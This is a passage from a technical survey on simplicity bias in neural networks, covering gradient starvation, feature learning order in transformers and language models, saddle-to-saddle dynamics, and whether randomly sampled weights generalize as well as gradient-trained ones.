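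Shah and colleagues found the same behaviour in data where they could define simplicity exactly, as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. A single threshold on one number separated the classes, while along each of the others the classes alternated in five or seven bands. Networks used only the single-threshold number, even when examples were lengthened to include 249 banded ones. Changing the activation function, the scale of the starting weights, dropout or weight decay made no difference, nor did switching to Adam or RMSProp, although a later section discusses optimizers that weaken the bias. When Shah and colleagues removed the single-threshold number, the same networks learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy.

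The bias persisted in another version where the easy number was uninformative for 10% of examples, which limits a classifier that uses it alone to 95% accuracy. A classifier that used the banded numbers could still reach 100%. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network, and the best networks still used only the easy number and scored 94% to 95% on new examples. So the bias can lower accuracy even when the test data come from the same source as the training data.

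### How one feature starves another

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named the likely mechanism gradient starvation. With the cross-entropy loss, an example's gradient is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. Once one feature has made the network confident in the correct label, the example contributes almost no gradient to any of the weights, including those that could learn its other features.

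Two features learned at different speeds show the effect. Suppose one hidden ReLU unit reads an easy feature of size 1 and another reads a hard feature of size ½, and both features occur in every example of a class. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be their contributions to the output for the correct label. If each unit's input and output weights start at the same size, the growth law that Tachet des Combes and colleagues derived for one feature becomes

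$$\frac{dz_1}{dt} = 2z_1 g, \qquad \frac{dz_2}{dt} = z_2 g, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{z_1 + z_2}},$$

where $g$ is the probability of the wrong label. Both contributions start at 0.01. The last column shows how far the hard feature would get in the same time if the easy one were absent.

| Time | Easy feature $z_1$ | Hard feature $z_2$ | Probability of wrong label $g$ | Hard feature trained alone |
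|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 5.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 16.6 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.015 | 2.5 |
| 691 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.00009 | 8.5 |

The network can learn the hard feature, but it learns the easy one first, which shrinks the gradient. Longer training doesn't help, because $z_2$ grows only like the square root of $z_1$. If a matching pair of units handles the other class, shuffling the easy feature changes its contribution from 9 to −9 for about half the examples. The hard feature contributes only 0.3, which is too little to compensate, so accuracy falls to about 50%. Shuffling the hard feature causes no errors. Shah and colleagues found this pattern.

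In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) studied the lazy regime with weight decay and proved that strengthening the stronger of two features lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one when the features partly share examples. They also trained a network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. After a slight shift left a narrow straight gap between them, it learned to separate the points along one axis only, with a boundary very close to them. Weight decay, dropout, batch normalization and Adam did not restore the curved boundary.

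A network's output can ignore a feature even when its hidden layers retain information about it. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, tested this on a ten-class version of the images, in which each digit always appeared with the same class of photograph. They trained a ResNet-18, then fitted a new linear classifier to its last-layer features on images that paired digits and photographs at random. At best, the classifier identified the photograph's class about 45% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 90% for a network trained on photographs alone. The hidden layers therefore kept some information about the photographs' classes, but much less than the photographs contain. In one version of the test, the classifier's accuracy fell by about 8 points between epochs 64 and 256.

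Tsoy and Konstantinov also proved that when a one-hidden-layer network starts from very small weights, the fastest-growing units gather around a few directions that depend on the data but not on the network's width. This may be why extra width did not help in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

### What makes a feature easy

In the two-feature example, the easy feature is the one that training learns faster. Tachet des Combes and colleagues showed that, in their simplified setting, learning time is inversely proportional to the size of the input and to how often it occurs. A class with three times as many examples reaches a given accuracy about three times as fast. Slow variation, low degree and alignment with the main directions of the data, discussed in earlier sections, also make a feature faster to learn. Shah and colleagues' count of straight pieces is another proxy for learning speed,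 and it fits their data because a boundary with many pieces takes longer to learn.

In real images, colour, texture and background tend to be easier features than object shape. Tsoy and Konstantinov cite earlier findings that convolutional networks often rely on texture more than on shape. Shah and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Hermann and Lampinen, which found that training can increase reliance on features that are already partly readable from an untrained network. If so, which features are easy depends partly on the architecture, even before training starts.

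### Lost margin and lost robustness

Relying on one feature leaves the decision boundary close to the examples. If each of $d$ features separates the classes by the same distance, a classifier that uses all of them has a margin $\sqrt{d}$ times that of a classifier that uses one, or about seven times with 50 features.

The theorems on margin maximization do not rule out a network that uses only the easy feature, because they measure margin relative to the size of the weights. In the two-unit example, the network with the largest output for its weight norm is one that uses only the easy feature. Shah and colleagues also proved that networks with one hidden layer favor the easy feature on data with one single-threshold number and one three-band number. They trained with the hinge loss, whose gradient is zero for an example once its output is large enough. After a fixed number of large-batch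 steps, the weights on the single-threshold number are larger than those on the three-band number by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

A small margin makes networks easy to fool. Shah and colleagues computed a single small change that misleads a DenseNet121 on many images, and 99.3% of that change fell on the digit. Such changes transferred between architectures trained on the number lists, because they all relied on the same feature. The networks remained confident even when the photograph contradicted the digit, so a system that flags unusual inputs by low confidence would miss these cases.

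### When more data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tried to predict which feature a network will use. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, which consists of the model plus whatever the model leaves unexplained:

$$\text{total bits} = L(p) + N \cdot (\text{bits per label, given model } p),$$

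where $L(p)$ is the length of the model's description and $N$ the number of examples. Suppose a colour shortcut costs 50 bits to describe and predicts the label 75% of the time, which leaves 0.81 bits per label. A model based on shape costs 2,000 bits and predicts perfectly. The shortcut gives the shorter description up to about 2,400 examples, and the shape model does after that. If the colour were right 90% of the time, the switch would come at about 4,200.

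In their test, a network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more, and the digit's colour matched the label 75% of the time. As predicted, a network with two hidden layers relied on colour when it had few examples and on shape when it had more. Another version had noisy labels, so shape was right only 85% of the time. Each image also had a pattern of pixels along one edge that showed which of two colour codes applied. A network that memorized 100 such patterns could predict every label, but this rule would fail on images with new patterns. In this version, more data eventually moved the network away from shape and made it less robust. Across all versions, the predicted and observed training-set sizes at which the network switched features had a correlation of 0.976.

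The agreement is impressive but partly built in, because Marty and colleagues estimated $L(p)$ by training the same kind of network on each feature separately and measuring how much data it needed. In effect, the theory predicts which feature the network will use from how quickly it learns each one alone. The network was also small, and its training included weight decay and early stopping. Each candidate model used a single type of feature, whereas real networks switched gradually and used both features near the switch.

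The theory also explains why more data would not help with Shah and colleagues' images. The digit already predicts every label, so switching to the photograph would not shorten the description at any $N$. The case with the unreliable easy number is less clear. That number leaves one bit unexplained for each of 4,000 training examples (10% of 40,000), so the theory predicts a switch only if the banded numbers take fewer than 4,000 bits to describe. Shah and colleagues did not measure this description length.

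### How much bias suits a task

If simple features can be either reliable or misleading, the best strength of the bias should vary between tasks. Chang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the smoothed CLIP models from the previous section on each task. More smoothing means a stronger bias. The table shows their results for a ResNet-50. The CIFAR-10 column averages accuracy on the original test set and two newer ones. The wildlife column averages F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on familiar and unfamiliar conditions in the iWildCam benchmark. In the last column, an attacker uses the network's gradients to change each pixel slightly.

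| Smoothing of ReLU | CIFAR-10 test sets | Wildlife photographs | CIFAR-10 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.74% | 34.94 | 41.21% |
| Slight | 91.04% | 36.61 | 40.68% |
| Moderate | 91.79% | 36.49 | 28.07% |
| Strong | 92.05% | Not reported | 26.59% |

The best-performing bias was weaker on the wildlife photographs than on CIFAR-10, but the gains from smoothing are small. With slight smoothing, the ResNet-50's score on unfamiliar wildlife conditions fell from 27.41 to 27.01, and its improvement came entirely from familiar conditions. A ResNet-101 improved on the unfamiliar conditions, from 27.47 to 30.93.

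Shah and colleagues blame simplicity bias for poor performance under changed conditions, while Chang and colleagues find that more simplicity bias often improves it. The results probably differ because the tests do. Shuffling the digits makes the simplest feature useless, whereas coarse image detail still predicts the class well in the newer CIFAR-10 test sets. The two groups also measure simplicity differently.

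### Remedies

The simplest remedy, averaging the predictions of several networks, works only when the networks rely on different features. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with 50 equally simple features and too few examples for one network to do well. Single networks reached about 75% accuracy, and averaging ten of them raised this by about 20 percentage points. When the data had one easy but noisy feature, every network used it and made the same mistakes, so averaging ten did not improve accuracy.

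Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, did not make networks use the hard features either. In one dataset, a classifier using every feature could withstand changes of size 0.62, and one using only the simpler features could withstand changes of size 0.30. Networks trained against changes of up to 0.25 withstood them using only the simpler features. Training failed against changes of 0.30 or more, and accuracy fell to 50%.

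Pezeshki and colleagues proposed replacing weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs, which they call spectral decoupling. In the lazy regime, this penalty removes the coupling that lets one feature starve another. On the crescents, it restored the curved boundary and widened the margin. But its benefit depends on differences between examples. In the two-unit example, where every example in a class has the same features, both contributions would stop growing at the same time, and the hard feature's contribution would remain small.

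The starting weights also affect which features a network uses. Shah and colleagues started training from a network that already relied on the banded numbers, and after they added the easy number, the network used both. When they started less than halfway from random weights to that network's weights, the trained network again used only the easy number. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data could similarly make complex features easier to learn, but they did not test this.

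Another approach is to train several models and force them to differ. In 2022 Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues reported that some models in such a set generalize better under changed conditions. If all the models fit the training data equally well, choosing among them requires examples from the changed conditions or knowledge of which features will remain reliable.

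## Transformers and language models: simple statistics first

Ordinary photographs and text don't come with a known list of features, as Shah and colleagues' images did, so other researchers have asked which statistics of the data a network relies on at each stage of training. They began with image classifiers and later studied transformers, the architecture behind most language models, in which attention layers let each token use information from other tokens.

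### A linear classifier first

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's early success a linear classifier can account for. Let $Y$ be the true label, $F$ the network's prediction and $L$ the linear classifier's. The mutual information $I(F;Y)$ is the number of bits that $F$ reveals about $Y$, and $I(F;Y \mid L)$ is the number it still reveals to someone who already knows $L$. The linear classifier's share of the network's success is

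$$\frac{I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid L)}{I(F;Y)}.$$

Suppose two classes are equally common and each classifier is right 80% of the time. The share is 1 if the classifiers always agree, but it is still 0.34 if their mistakes are unrelated, because both are often right on the same examples.

One task was to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When a convolutional network first matched the linear classifier's performance, the linear classifier explained a 0.80 share of the network's success. The share was only 0.31 for an artificial classifier that was equally informative but made unrelated mistakes. The measure compares only predictions, so the network's decision boundary may already be complicated at this point. The network later became much more accurate, but the amount of its success that the linear classifier explained stayed level, even after the network had fitted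 every training example.

Nakkiran and colleagues did not explain why training starts this way or which measure of complexity rises as it continues.

### Means before higher-order statistics

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) studied simplicity in the data rather than in the learned function. They first analysed a single unit trained to separate two classes. To a first approximation, the gradient depends only on the class means, so the weights move along the difference between them. The next term in the approximation adds the covariances, which describe how much the inputs vary and how they vary together.

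For example, let the class means be $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and let the first input have variance 4 within each class and the second variance 1. Early in training the weights are proportional to $(1, 1)$, which classifies 81% of normally distributed examples correctly. Once the covariances affect training, the weights approach the direction $(\tfrac14, 1)$, which relies mostly on the less variable second input and classifies 87% correctly. The decision boundary is a straight line throughout, so the unit uses more complex statistics but still computes the same kind of function.

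To test deeper networks, they trained a ResNet-18 on artificial copies of CIFAR-10 and measured its accuracy on the real test images. They compared it with the same network trained on the real images from the same starting weights.

| Training images | Statistics that match CIFAR-10 | Steps with the same test accuracy as real training |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from one normal distribution per class | Means and covariances | About 50 |
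| Generated by one adversarial network per class | Also some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 |
| Generated by a diffusion model | More of the higher-order statistics | About 2,000 |

The same pattern appeared in a vision transformer and in a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, so it does not depend on random starting weights. However, 2,000 steps is only about five of the 200 epochs, and two networks with equal accuracy may still make different mistakes.

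### Changing the statistics of an image

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment. They trained networks on real images and tested them on altered ones. If a network uses only means and covariances, giving a picture of one class the means and covariances of another should change its answer. For a single pixel with mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$ in class A, the edit that does this with the smallest average change is

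$$x \mapsto \mu_B + \frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_A}(x - \mu_A).$$

For whole images, a matrix built from the two covariances replaces the ratio. The edits can look mild to people. When Belrose and colleagues matched each pixel's distribution in a photograph of a Pekinese to that of goldfish pictures, the result still clearly showed a dog, with slightly redder fur.

Early in training, networks often classified images by their edited statistics. After 1,024 of 65,536 steps on CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, assigned over 40% of the images with edited means and covariances to the class whose statistics they now had, compared with 10% for guessing. By the end of training, the share assigned to that class had often fallen below 10%.

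Belrose and colleagues also deleted the higher-order statistics by drawing images that were as random as the chosen statistics allowed. On some datasets, networks early in training classified images with independently drawn pixels more accurately than real photographs. Street photographs of house numbers were an exception, since no network did better than chance on images that preserved only their first-order statistics. Belrose and colleagues suspect that the variety of colours and fonts makes those statistics uninformative.

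### Language models on n-gram text

The same idea applies to text. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ tokens. Suppose we represent a text by one number for each combination of position and possible token, equal to 1 if that token is at that position and 0 otherwise. The average of one such number is the frequency of that token at that position. The average of a product of two is the frequency of two tokens occurring together at given positions. Single-token frequencies (unigrams) correspond to means, and the frequencies of neighbouring pairs (bigrams) are second-order statistics.

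Belrose and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights and published checkpoints from throughout training. They counted n-grams in Pythia's training text, generated new text from those frequencies alone and measured each checkpoint's loss on it. The lowest achievable average loss is 2.89 bits per byte on the unigram text and 2.04 on the bigram text.

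The models' loss on unigram text reached an early low before their loss on bigram text did, with both lows coming after roughly 64 to 256 training steps. The two losses then rose until about step 1,024 and fell again. Loss on text built from three- and four-token frequencies did not rise, although on the three-token text it levelled off at about the same stage.

Loss on bigram text can rise without the models getting worse at real text. In bigram text, only the previous token affects the next one, so earlier tokens don't help predict it. If "cat" and "dog" are equally likely after "the", a model that predicts 50% for each has a loss of 1 bit. If an earlier word leads the model to predict 90% and 10%, its loss averages 1.74 bits. Belrose and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated features displace the early n-gram knowledge, and that larger models have more room to retain it.

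They attribute the later fall to in-context learning, in which a model uses the earlier part of a sequence to improve its predictions for the rest. In the 12-billion-weight model, loss on bigram text did not begin to fall over the course of a sequence until after step 8,000. This evidence is a correlation in time. Smaller models' loss rose again late in training. Retraining with different random seeds changed the curves very little.

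### Limiting how many words interact

Counting long n-grams soon becomes impractical because most of them are very rare. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) instead limited the complexity of text by limiting the order of interactions between tokens, which is the number of tokens an interaction involves. For example, "hot" and "dog" together make "mustard" likely even though neither does so alone, so the three words form an interaction of order three.

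They built a simplified transformer that predicts a hidden token using attention weights that do not depend on the input. With one layer, the contributions from the other tokens are added together, so the model captures only interactions between pairs of tokens. Between layers, the network squares its signals, which multiplies contributions from different tokens. Each extra layer doubles the number of other tokens that can jointly affect the prediction, so $n$ layers can capture interactions among up to $2^{n-1} + 1$ tokens, including the hidden one.

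Rende and colleagues trained such models on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, and used them to rewrite 620 passages word by word. In the order-three version, one character was a "very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". They then trained an ordinary four-layer transformer to predict hidden words in the real stories and tested it on the rewritten passages.

| Layers in the rewriting model | Highest order of interaction | Loss of the ordinary transformer on the rewritten text |
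|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Nearly flat after 10,000 steps |
| 4 | 9 | Nearly flat after 30,000 steps |
| 6 | 33 | Still falling at 100,000 steps |

The results were similar on text from Wikipedia and for a two-layer model that predicted the next token, as most language models do. That model's loss on the low-order text levelled off within 500 steps. Rende and colleagues could not rule out that their rewritten passages kept traces of the originals. In a cleaner test on artificial sequences with interactions of order four, the simplified transformer's loss plateaued first at the loss of the best order-two model and then at that of the best order-three model.

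### From early training to the finished model

These experiments are good evidence about what networks learn first, but weaker evidence about what they have learned by the end of training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the early linear classifier still explained part of the final network's performance, whereas Belrose and colleagues' image networks stopped following the simple statistics. These findings are compatible, because a network that has learned to recognize shapes can still correctly classify the photographs that the linear classifier got right, even if altering their average colour doesn't change its answer.

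Nakkiran and colleagues proved that SGD can overfit and still keep the accuracy of a good simple solution, but only for a linear model. The first input agrees with the label for a fraction $1-p$ of examples, and the other inputs allow the model to memorize the rest. If SGD starts close enough to the rule that uses only the first input, it fits every training example and still classifies about a fraction $1-p$ of new examples correctly.

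The order of learning may also reflect the data as much as any preference of the network. Belrose and colleagues expand the loss around the average input and argue that the low-order terms account for most of the loss at the start, so gradient descent reduces them first. A network could learn in this order and still end up with a complex function.

The evidence is also limited in scale. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion weights and dates from 2023, and Rende and colleagues' ordinary transformers had two and four layers. All these language experiments follow models only as they learn to predict text, not through the further training that turns them into assistants. They therefore leave open whether the much larger models of 2026 learn in the same order.

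### A preference for low sensitivity

Other studies compare the functions that different architectures learn. They measure sensitivity, as in the seven-bit experiments, but for text they change single tokens instead of single bits. For 40-bit strings, sensitivity is 1 for the parity of all the bits, 0.1 for the parity of four of them, and about 0.5 for a typical random function.

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a memory forward. With weights drawn from a wide range, random transformers were much more likely than random LSTMs to compute functions of very low sensitivity. With standard starting weights, both had low sensitivity, though the transformers' was somewhat lower. When trained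 on 1,000 random strings with random labels, both became more sensitive, but the transformers were less sensitive than the LSTMs once both had fitted every label.

The difference affects which rules each network can learn.

| Task | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | Struggled to fit the training data | Generalized well |
| Parity of 4 bits out of 40 | Generalized well | Fitted the training data, near chance on new strings |
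| The same, with 5–20% of training labels wrong | Perfect on new strings | Near chance on new strings |
| Random rule on 5 bits out of 50, with 10% of training labels wrong | Perfect on new strings | Struggled to exceed 75% on new strings |

Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that low sensitivity does not directly explain the transformers' success on sparse parities. They also report two results that do not fit their hypothesis. The two architectures did about equally well when strings varied in length, and the transformers did not consistently end up with lower sensitivity on two collections of film reviews.

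One explanation for the bias is that sensitive functions occupy little of the weight space. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that transformers can express highly sensitive functions, but only at isolated weight settings. On long enough inputs, tiny changes to those weights tend to produce a much less sensitive function. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a randomly initialized transformer has probability zero of encoding a function for which every input has at least one bit whose change alters the output. This class includes parity, but it also includes copying the first bit, which transformers learn easily at practical input lengths, so the theory overstates the bias in that case.

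Design choices also affect what transformers learn. The 2024 paper notes that layer normalization helps them learn rules that depend on few bits. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) found a related effect in transformers that forecast numerical series. When a series mixed a slow wave and a fast wave, a model that read it in blocks of 16 values largely missed the fast wave, while smaller blocks preserved more of the fast variation.

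In 2024 Vasudeva and colleagues extended sensitivity beyond bit strings. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) reports their finding that lower sensitivity is associated with better robustness and flatter minima. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that average sensitivity has notable drawbacks and proposes noise stability instead. In the theory of Boolean functions, noise stability is how well a function's outputs agree when random noise affects all the input bits, not just one.

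Low sensitivity is a handicap when changing a single token should change the answer. The 2025 paper on graph searching studies such a task. A model has to find the path to a target named in the question, so changing the target token changes the whole answer.

Errors in the inputs can cause a subtler failure. Suppose the label is 1 only when three bits are all 1, and noise flips each bit of the training inputs with probability 0.25. If all strings are equally common, a noisy input of 111 came from a clean 111 only 42% of the time. The best prediction from the noisy data is therefore always 0. This constant function has zero sensitivity, but it is wrong on a clean 111. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) found that LSTMs generally failed to learn Boolean functions from noisy inputs, while transformers learned some functions but not others. It attributes the transformers' failures to their preference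 for low sensitivity.

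## What the cases share, and whether the bias comes from gradient descent or the architecture

The ten learning problems differ in which solutions training prefers, in what sense those solutions are simple, and in what produces the preference.

| Problem | Preferred solution | Measure of simplicity | Main source of the preference | What removes or changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | The fit nearest the start, or a sparse fit with squared weights and a small start | L2 norm, or L1 norm | Gradients that combine the inputs, and the parametrization | Different or larger starting weights |
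| Matrix completion | A few large singular values | Effective rank | Multiplied factors that start small | Training the entries directly |
| Classification | The widest margin | L2 norm of the weights | Gradient descent and the exponential tail of the loss | Full-batch Adam, or a loss with a heavier tail |
| Finite steps and noise | Flat solutions, or outputs spread over many units | Curvature, size of the gradients | Step size, small batches, dropout | Tiny steps without noise |
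| Sums of sine waves | Slow waves first | Frequency | The neural tangent kernel | Fourier features |
| Joining points | Curves that bend little | Representation cost | Weight decay, or small starting weights | Large starting weights without weight decay |
| Parities | Products of few bits | Degree, leap | Stronger gradients for short products | Unbalanced inputs, or few irrelevant bits |
| Random weights on bits | Functions with short descriptions | Lempel-Ziv complexity | The architecture, before any training | Tanh units with large weights |
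| Easy and hard features | The feature that training learns fastest | Pieces in the decision boundary | Gradients that shrink once predictions are confident | In some cases, a penalty on squared outputs |
| Transformers and text | Frequencies of short sequences first | Number of interacting tokens | The share of the loss that each statistic explains | Further training |

A solution can be simple by one of these measures and complex by another. In the 2×2 matrix with one missing entry, lowering the effective rank raised every norm. For the equation $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$, the flattest fit was $(5, 0)$, but training from a very small start led to $(0, 2.5)$. The seven-bit function that is 1 only on 1111111 has very low sensitivity but the highest possible degree.

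A function can also be simple to compute but hard to find. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* points out that a network needs only a few units, in proportion to $k$, to compute a known parity of $k$ bits, however many other bits the input contains. Finding which $k$ of the $d$ input bits matter takes far more units. When gradients have errors of constant size, it requires roughly $d^{k-1}$ units that respond in different ways, ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the number that the last part of the parity section gave as sufficient. For 4 hidden bits among 50, that is on the order of 125,000 units.

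### Growing one unit at a time

In several of the cases, the loss alternates between long plateaus and sudden drops when training starts from small weights. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, propose a common explanation based on saddles, points where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction.

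Suppose a network with one ReLU unit has reached its lowest possible loss. Copying the unit and giving each copy half of the output weight produces a wider network that computes the same function. Its gradient is still zero, but the extra unit usually adds a direction in which the loss can fall. So the best solution of a narrow network reappears in every wider network, usually as a saddle. Zhang, Saxe and Latham proved that wider networks contain these copies of narrow solutions whether the unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head.

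They also showed that a wide network can behave like a narrow one during training. Two units with equal weights receive equal gradients, so they stay equal under gradient flow. ReLU units with proportional weights stay proportional. If training breaks one of these ties, the network gains one effective unit and can move to the next saddle. In this account, simple solutions are those that need few units, which means low rank in a linear network, few bends in a ReLU network and few heads in an attention model.

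For networks with one hidden layer, Zhang, Saxe and Latham explain why training would break the ties one at a time, and the reason depends on the architecture. In linear networks, all units grow fastest in the same direction, which is also the reason behind greedy low-rank learning. The data therefore determine how clearly the stages separate.

In a simplified attention model without the softmax, the separation comes from the starting weights. While a head is close to zero, it grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size. With a rate constant of 1, a head that starts at 0.02 reaches size 1 at time 49. A head that starts at 0.01 has only reached about 0.02 by then, so the first head does nearly all the early learning.

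This account fits matrix completion and squared-weight regression with small initialization, as well as staircase functions, for which Abbe and colleagues described the same movement from saddle to saddle. It does not apply to plain linear regression, which has no saddles, or to lazy training, in which errors shrink smoothly. It also does not explain the effects of noise, the bias of random networks, or why the margin keeps widening after the model classifies every training example correctly. For transformers, the analysis covers only the simplified attention model.

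Even where it applies, the proofs are incomplete. Zhang, Saxe and Latham say their argument that training follows these paths is heuristic. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) analyses only how these networks leave the first saddle, where all weights are zero. In the best direction for leaving it, the largest singular value of layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as large as any other, so at least twice as large at layer 16.

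Learning in stages does not always involve saddles either. In *Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows*, Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien (2026) studied a form of mirror descent on matrices in which the rank rises in steps. The matrix keeps changing between steps, whereas near a saddle it would stay nearly still. They warn against extrapolating from diagonal linear networks, such as the squared-weight model, to matrix factorization or other architectures.

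### The case for random sampling

Saddle-to-saddle learning is a property of gradient-based training, but the optimizer matters much less under the volume hypothesis. If most weight settings that fit the training data also generalize well, almost any method that finds a perfect fit will usually find one that generalizes well.

Chiang and colleagues tested this with guess-and-check, which redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. They reported that such networks generalized about as well as SGD-trained networks with a similar loss, and that the randomly drawn networks improved with width. In 2021, Mingard and colleagues had argued that SGD itself behaves roughly like random sampling among perfect fits. Belrose and colleagues describe supporting evidence that SGD tended to find the same functions that random sampling made likely. But Peleg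 and Hein note that the 2021 argument relies on approximations that require infinitely wide networks.

A short calculation shows how guess-and-check could work. Suppose a random network computes the true function with probability one in a million, so that it turns up after about a million draws. A function that is wrong on more than 5% of inputs fits 600 random examples with probability at most $0.95^{600}$, or about 4 in $10^{14}$. Over a million draws, the probability that guess-and-check accepts such a function is at most about 4 in 100 million. Pakman and colleagues attribute this argument to 2024 papers by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues.

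The calculation depends on the true function being common among random networks. Pakman and colleagues therefore see the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias in the parameter-function map. They argue that volume alone explains little, because whether a set of weights generalizes well depends on the target as well as the training data.

### Where gradient descent does better

Guess-and-check is practical only for tiny training sets, because a function chosen at random has a one in 4.3 billion chance of correctly labeling 32 examples from two classes. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images per training set for this comparison.

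Peleg and Hein found two problems with the evidence from Chiang and colleagues. First, as described in the first section, the large starting weights made SGD stop improving early. Second, the comparison between widths depended on how the loss was rescaled. Chiang and colleagues divided each network's output by the product of its layers' norms. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the output on the data, the trend reversed, and wider random networks did worse at equal loss.

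Their own comparison used average test accuracy, which needs no rescaling. Across three architectures and two datasets, SGD's accuracy improved as the networks became wider, while that of random networks stayed about the same. The probability that a random network fitted the data did not change with width. Adding depth lowered the accuracy of random networks, and SGD's accuracy stayed the same or fell, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

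In another test, Peleg and Hein started SGD from random networks that already classified every training image correctly. Continued training improved test accuracy in almost every case. As in the classification problems, SGD can keep widening the margin after it fits every label. So in these small problems, the networks that generalize best make up only a small part of those that fit the training data perfectly.

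*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves a similar result for matrix problems. Each entry of a product of two random matrices is a sum of many small random terms, so as the inner dimension grows, the entries behave like independent normal variables. Knowing some entries then reveals nothing about the others, so guess-and-check on a very wide factorization does no better on the unknown part of the matrix than one random draw that ignores the data. For two-layer linear factorizations, gradient descent from a small initialization provably recovers the matrix at any width, under standard conditions on the measurements.

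Depth has the opposite effect in this setting. Multiplying many random matrices stretches some directions much more than others. If each layer widened the gap between two directions by a factor of 1.5, twenty layers would widen it by a factor of about 3,300. A deep random product, rescaled to a fixed size, is therefore close to rank 1. The paper proves that if the true matrix has rank 1, the probability that guess-and-check generalizes well approaches 1 as depth grows. This differs from the result for image networks, but the theorem assumes a target that matches the bias of deep products. In experiments on 5×5 matrices, random sampling got worse with width and better with depth, as predicted.

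### Larger training sets

The strongest recent evidence for the volume hypothesis comes from larger training sets. According to Pakman and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2026) used simulation methods from molecular physics to estimate how many weight settings give each level of performance. In many of their models, most settings with low training loss generalized at least as well as networks trained by carefully tuned SGD. In one example, the advantage over SGD disappeared once the network was wide enough.

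Pakman and colleagues suspected that the disagreement came from the amount of data, so they measured the gap at 30, 300 and 600 images. Guess-and-check would take far too long on ten-class problems of this size. They instead used networks whose weights can only be $+1$ or $-1$, so that volume is a number of weight settings, and estimated that number with the Wang-Landau algorithm. The algorithm moves between weight settings by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate of how common each combination of training and test accuracy is, and favours moves to combinations with low estimates. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates reflect how common each one is.

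The base network has one convolutional layer, one hidden layer of 64 units and 75,958 weights. The table shows its test accuracy on MNIST, where random guessing would get about 10%.

| Training images | Random perfect fits | Gradient training, full batch | Gradient training, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

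The figures for random fits give the accuracy at which the estimated number of perfect fits peaks, not an average over actual draws. The number falls so steeply on either side of the peak that a random draw would almost certainly have close to that accuracy. Gradient training used Adam with a method adapted to binary weights.

The full-batch advantage fell from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points, but accuracy gaps tend to shrink as both methods approach 100%. The advantage grew when measured by the ratio of errors. Random fits made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient training at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, so the advantage shrank by both measures.

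The trend is also uneven. Pakman and colleagues made twelve comparisons, using three networks, two datasets and two batch settings. The gap narrowed in all twelve between 30 and 300 images, but widened in four between 300 and 600. Wider networks also improved the random fits, unlike in Peleg and Hein's experiments. These results support the view that architecture matters more as data accumulate, but the gap had not closed at 600 images, which is only one hundredth of the MNIST training set.

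### The odds of drawing a language model

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* estimates volume for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. It measures volume as the chance that weights drawn from the starting distribution land in the region around the trained weights where the model's predictions change by at most 0.01 nats (a unit of information) on average. The estimate is one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, or about 12 decimal digits per weight. The method rarely overestimates, so the true chance may be larger, but the paper does not establish by how much.

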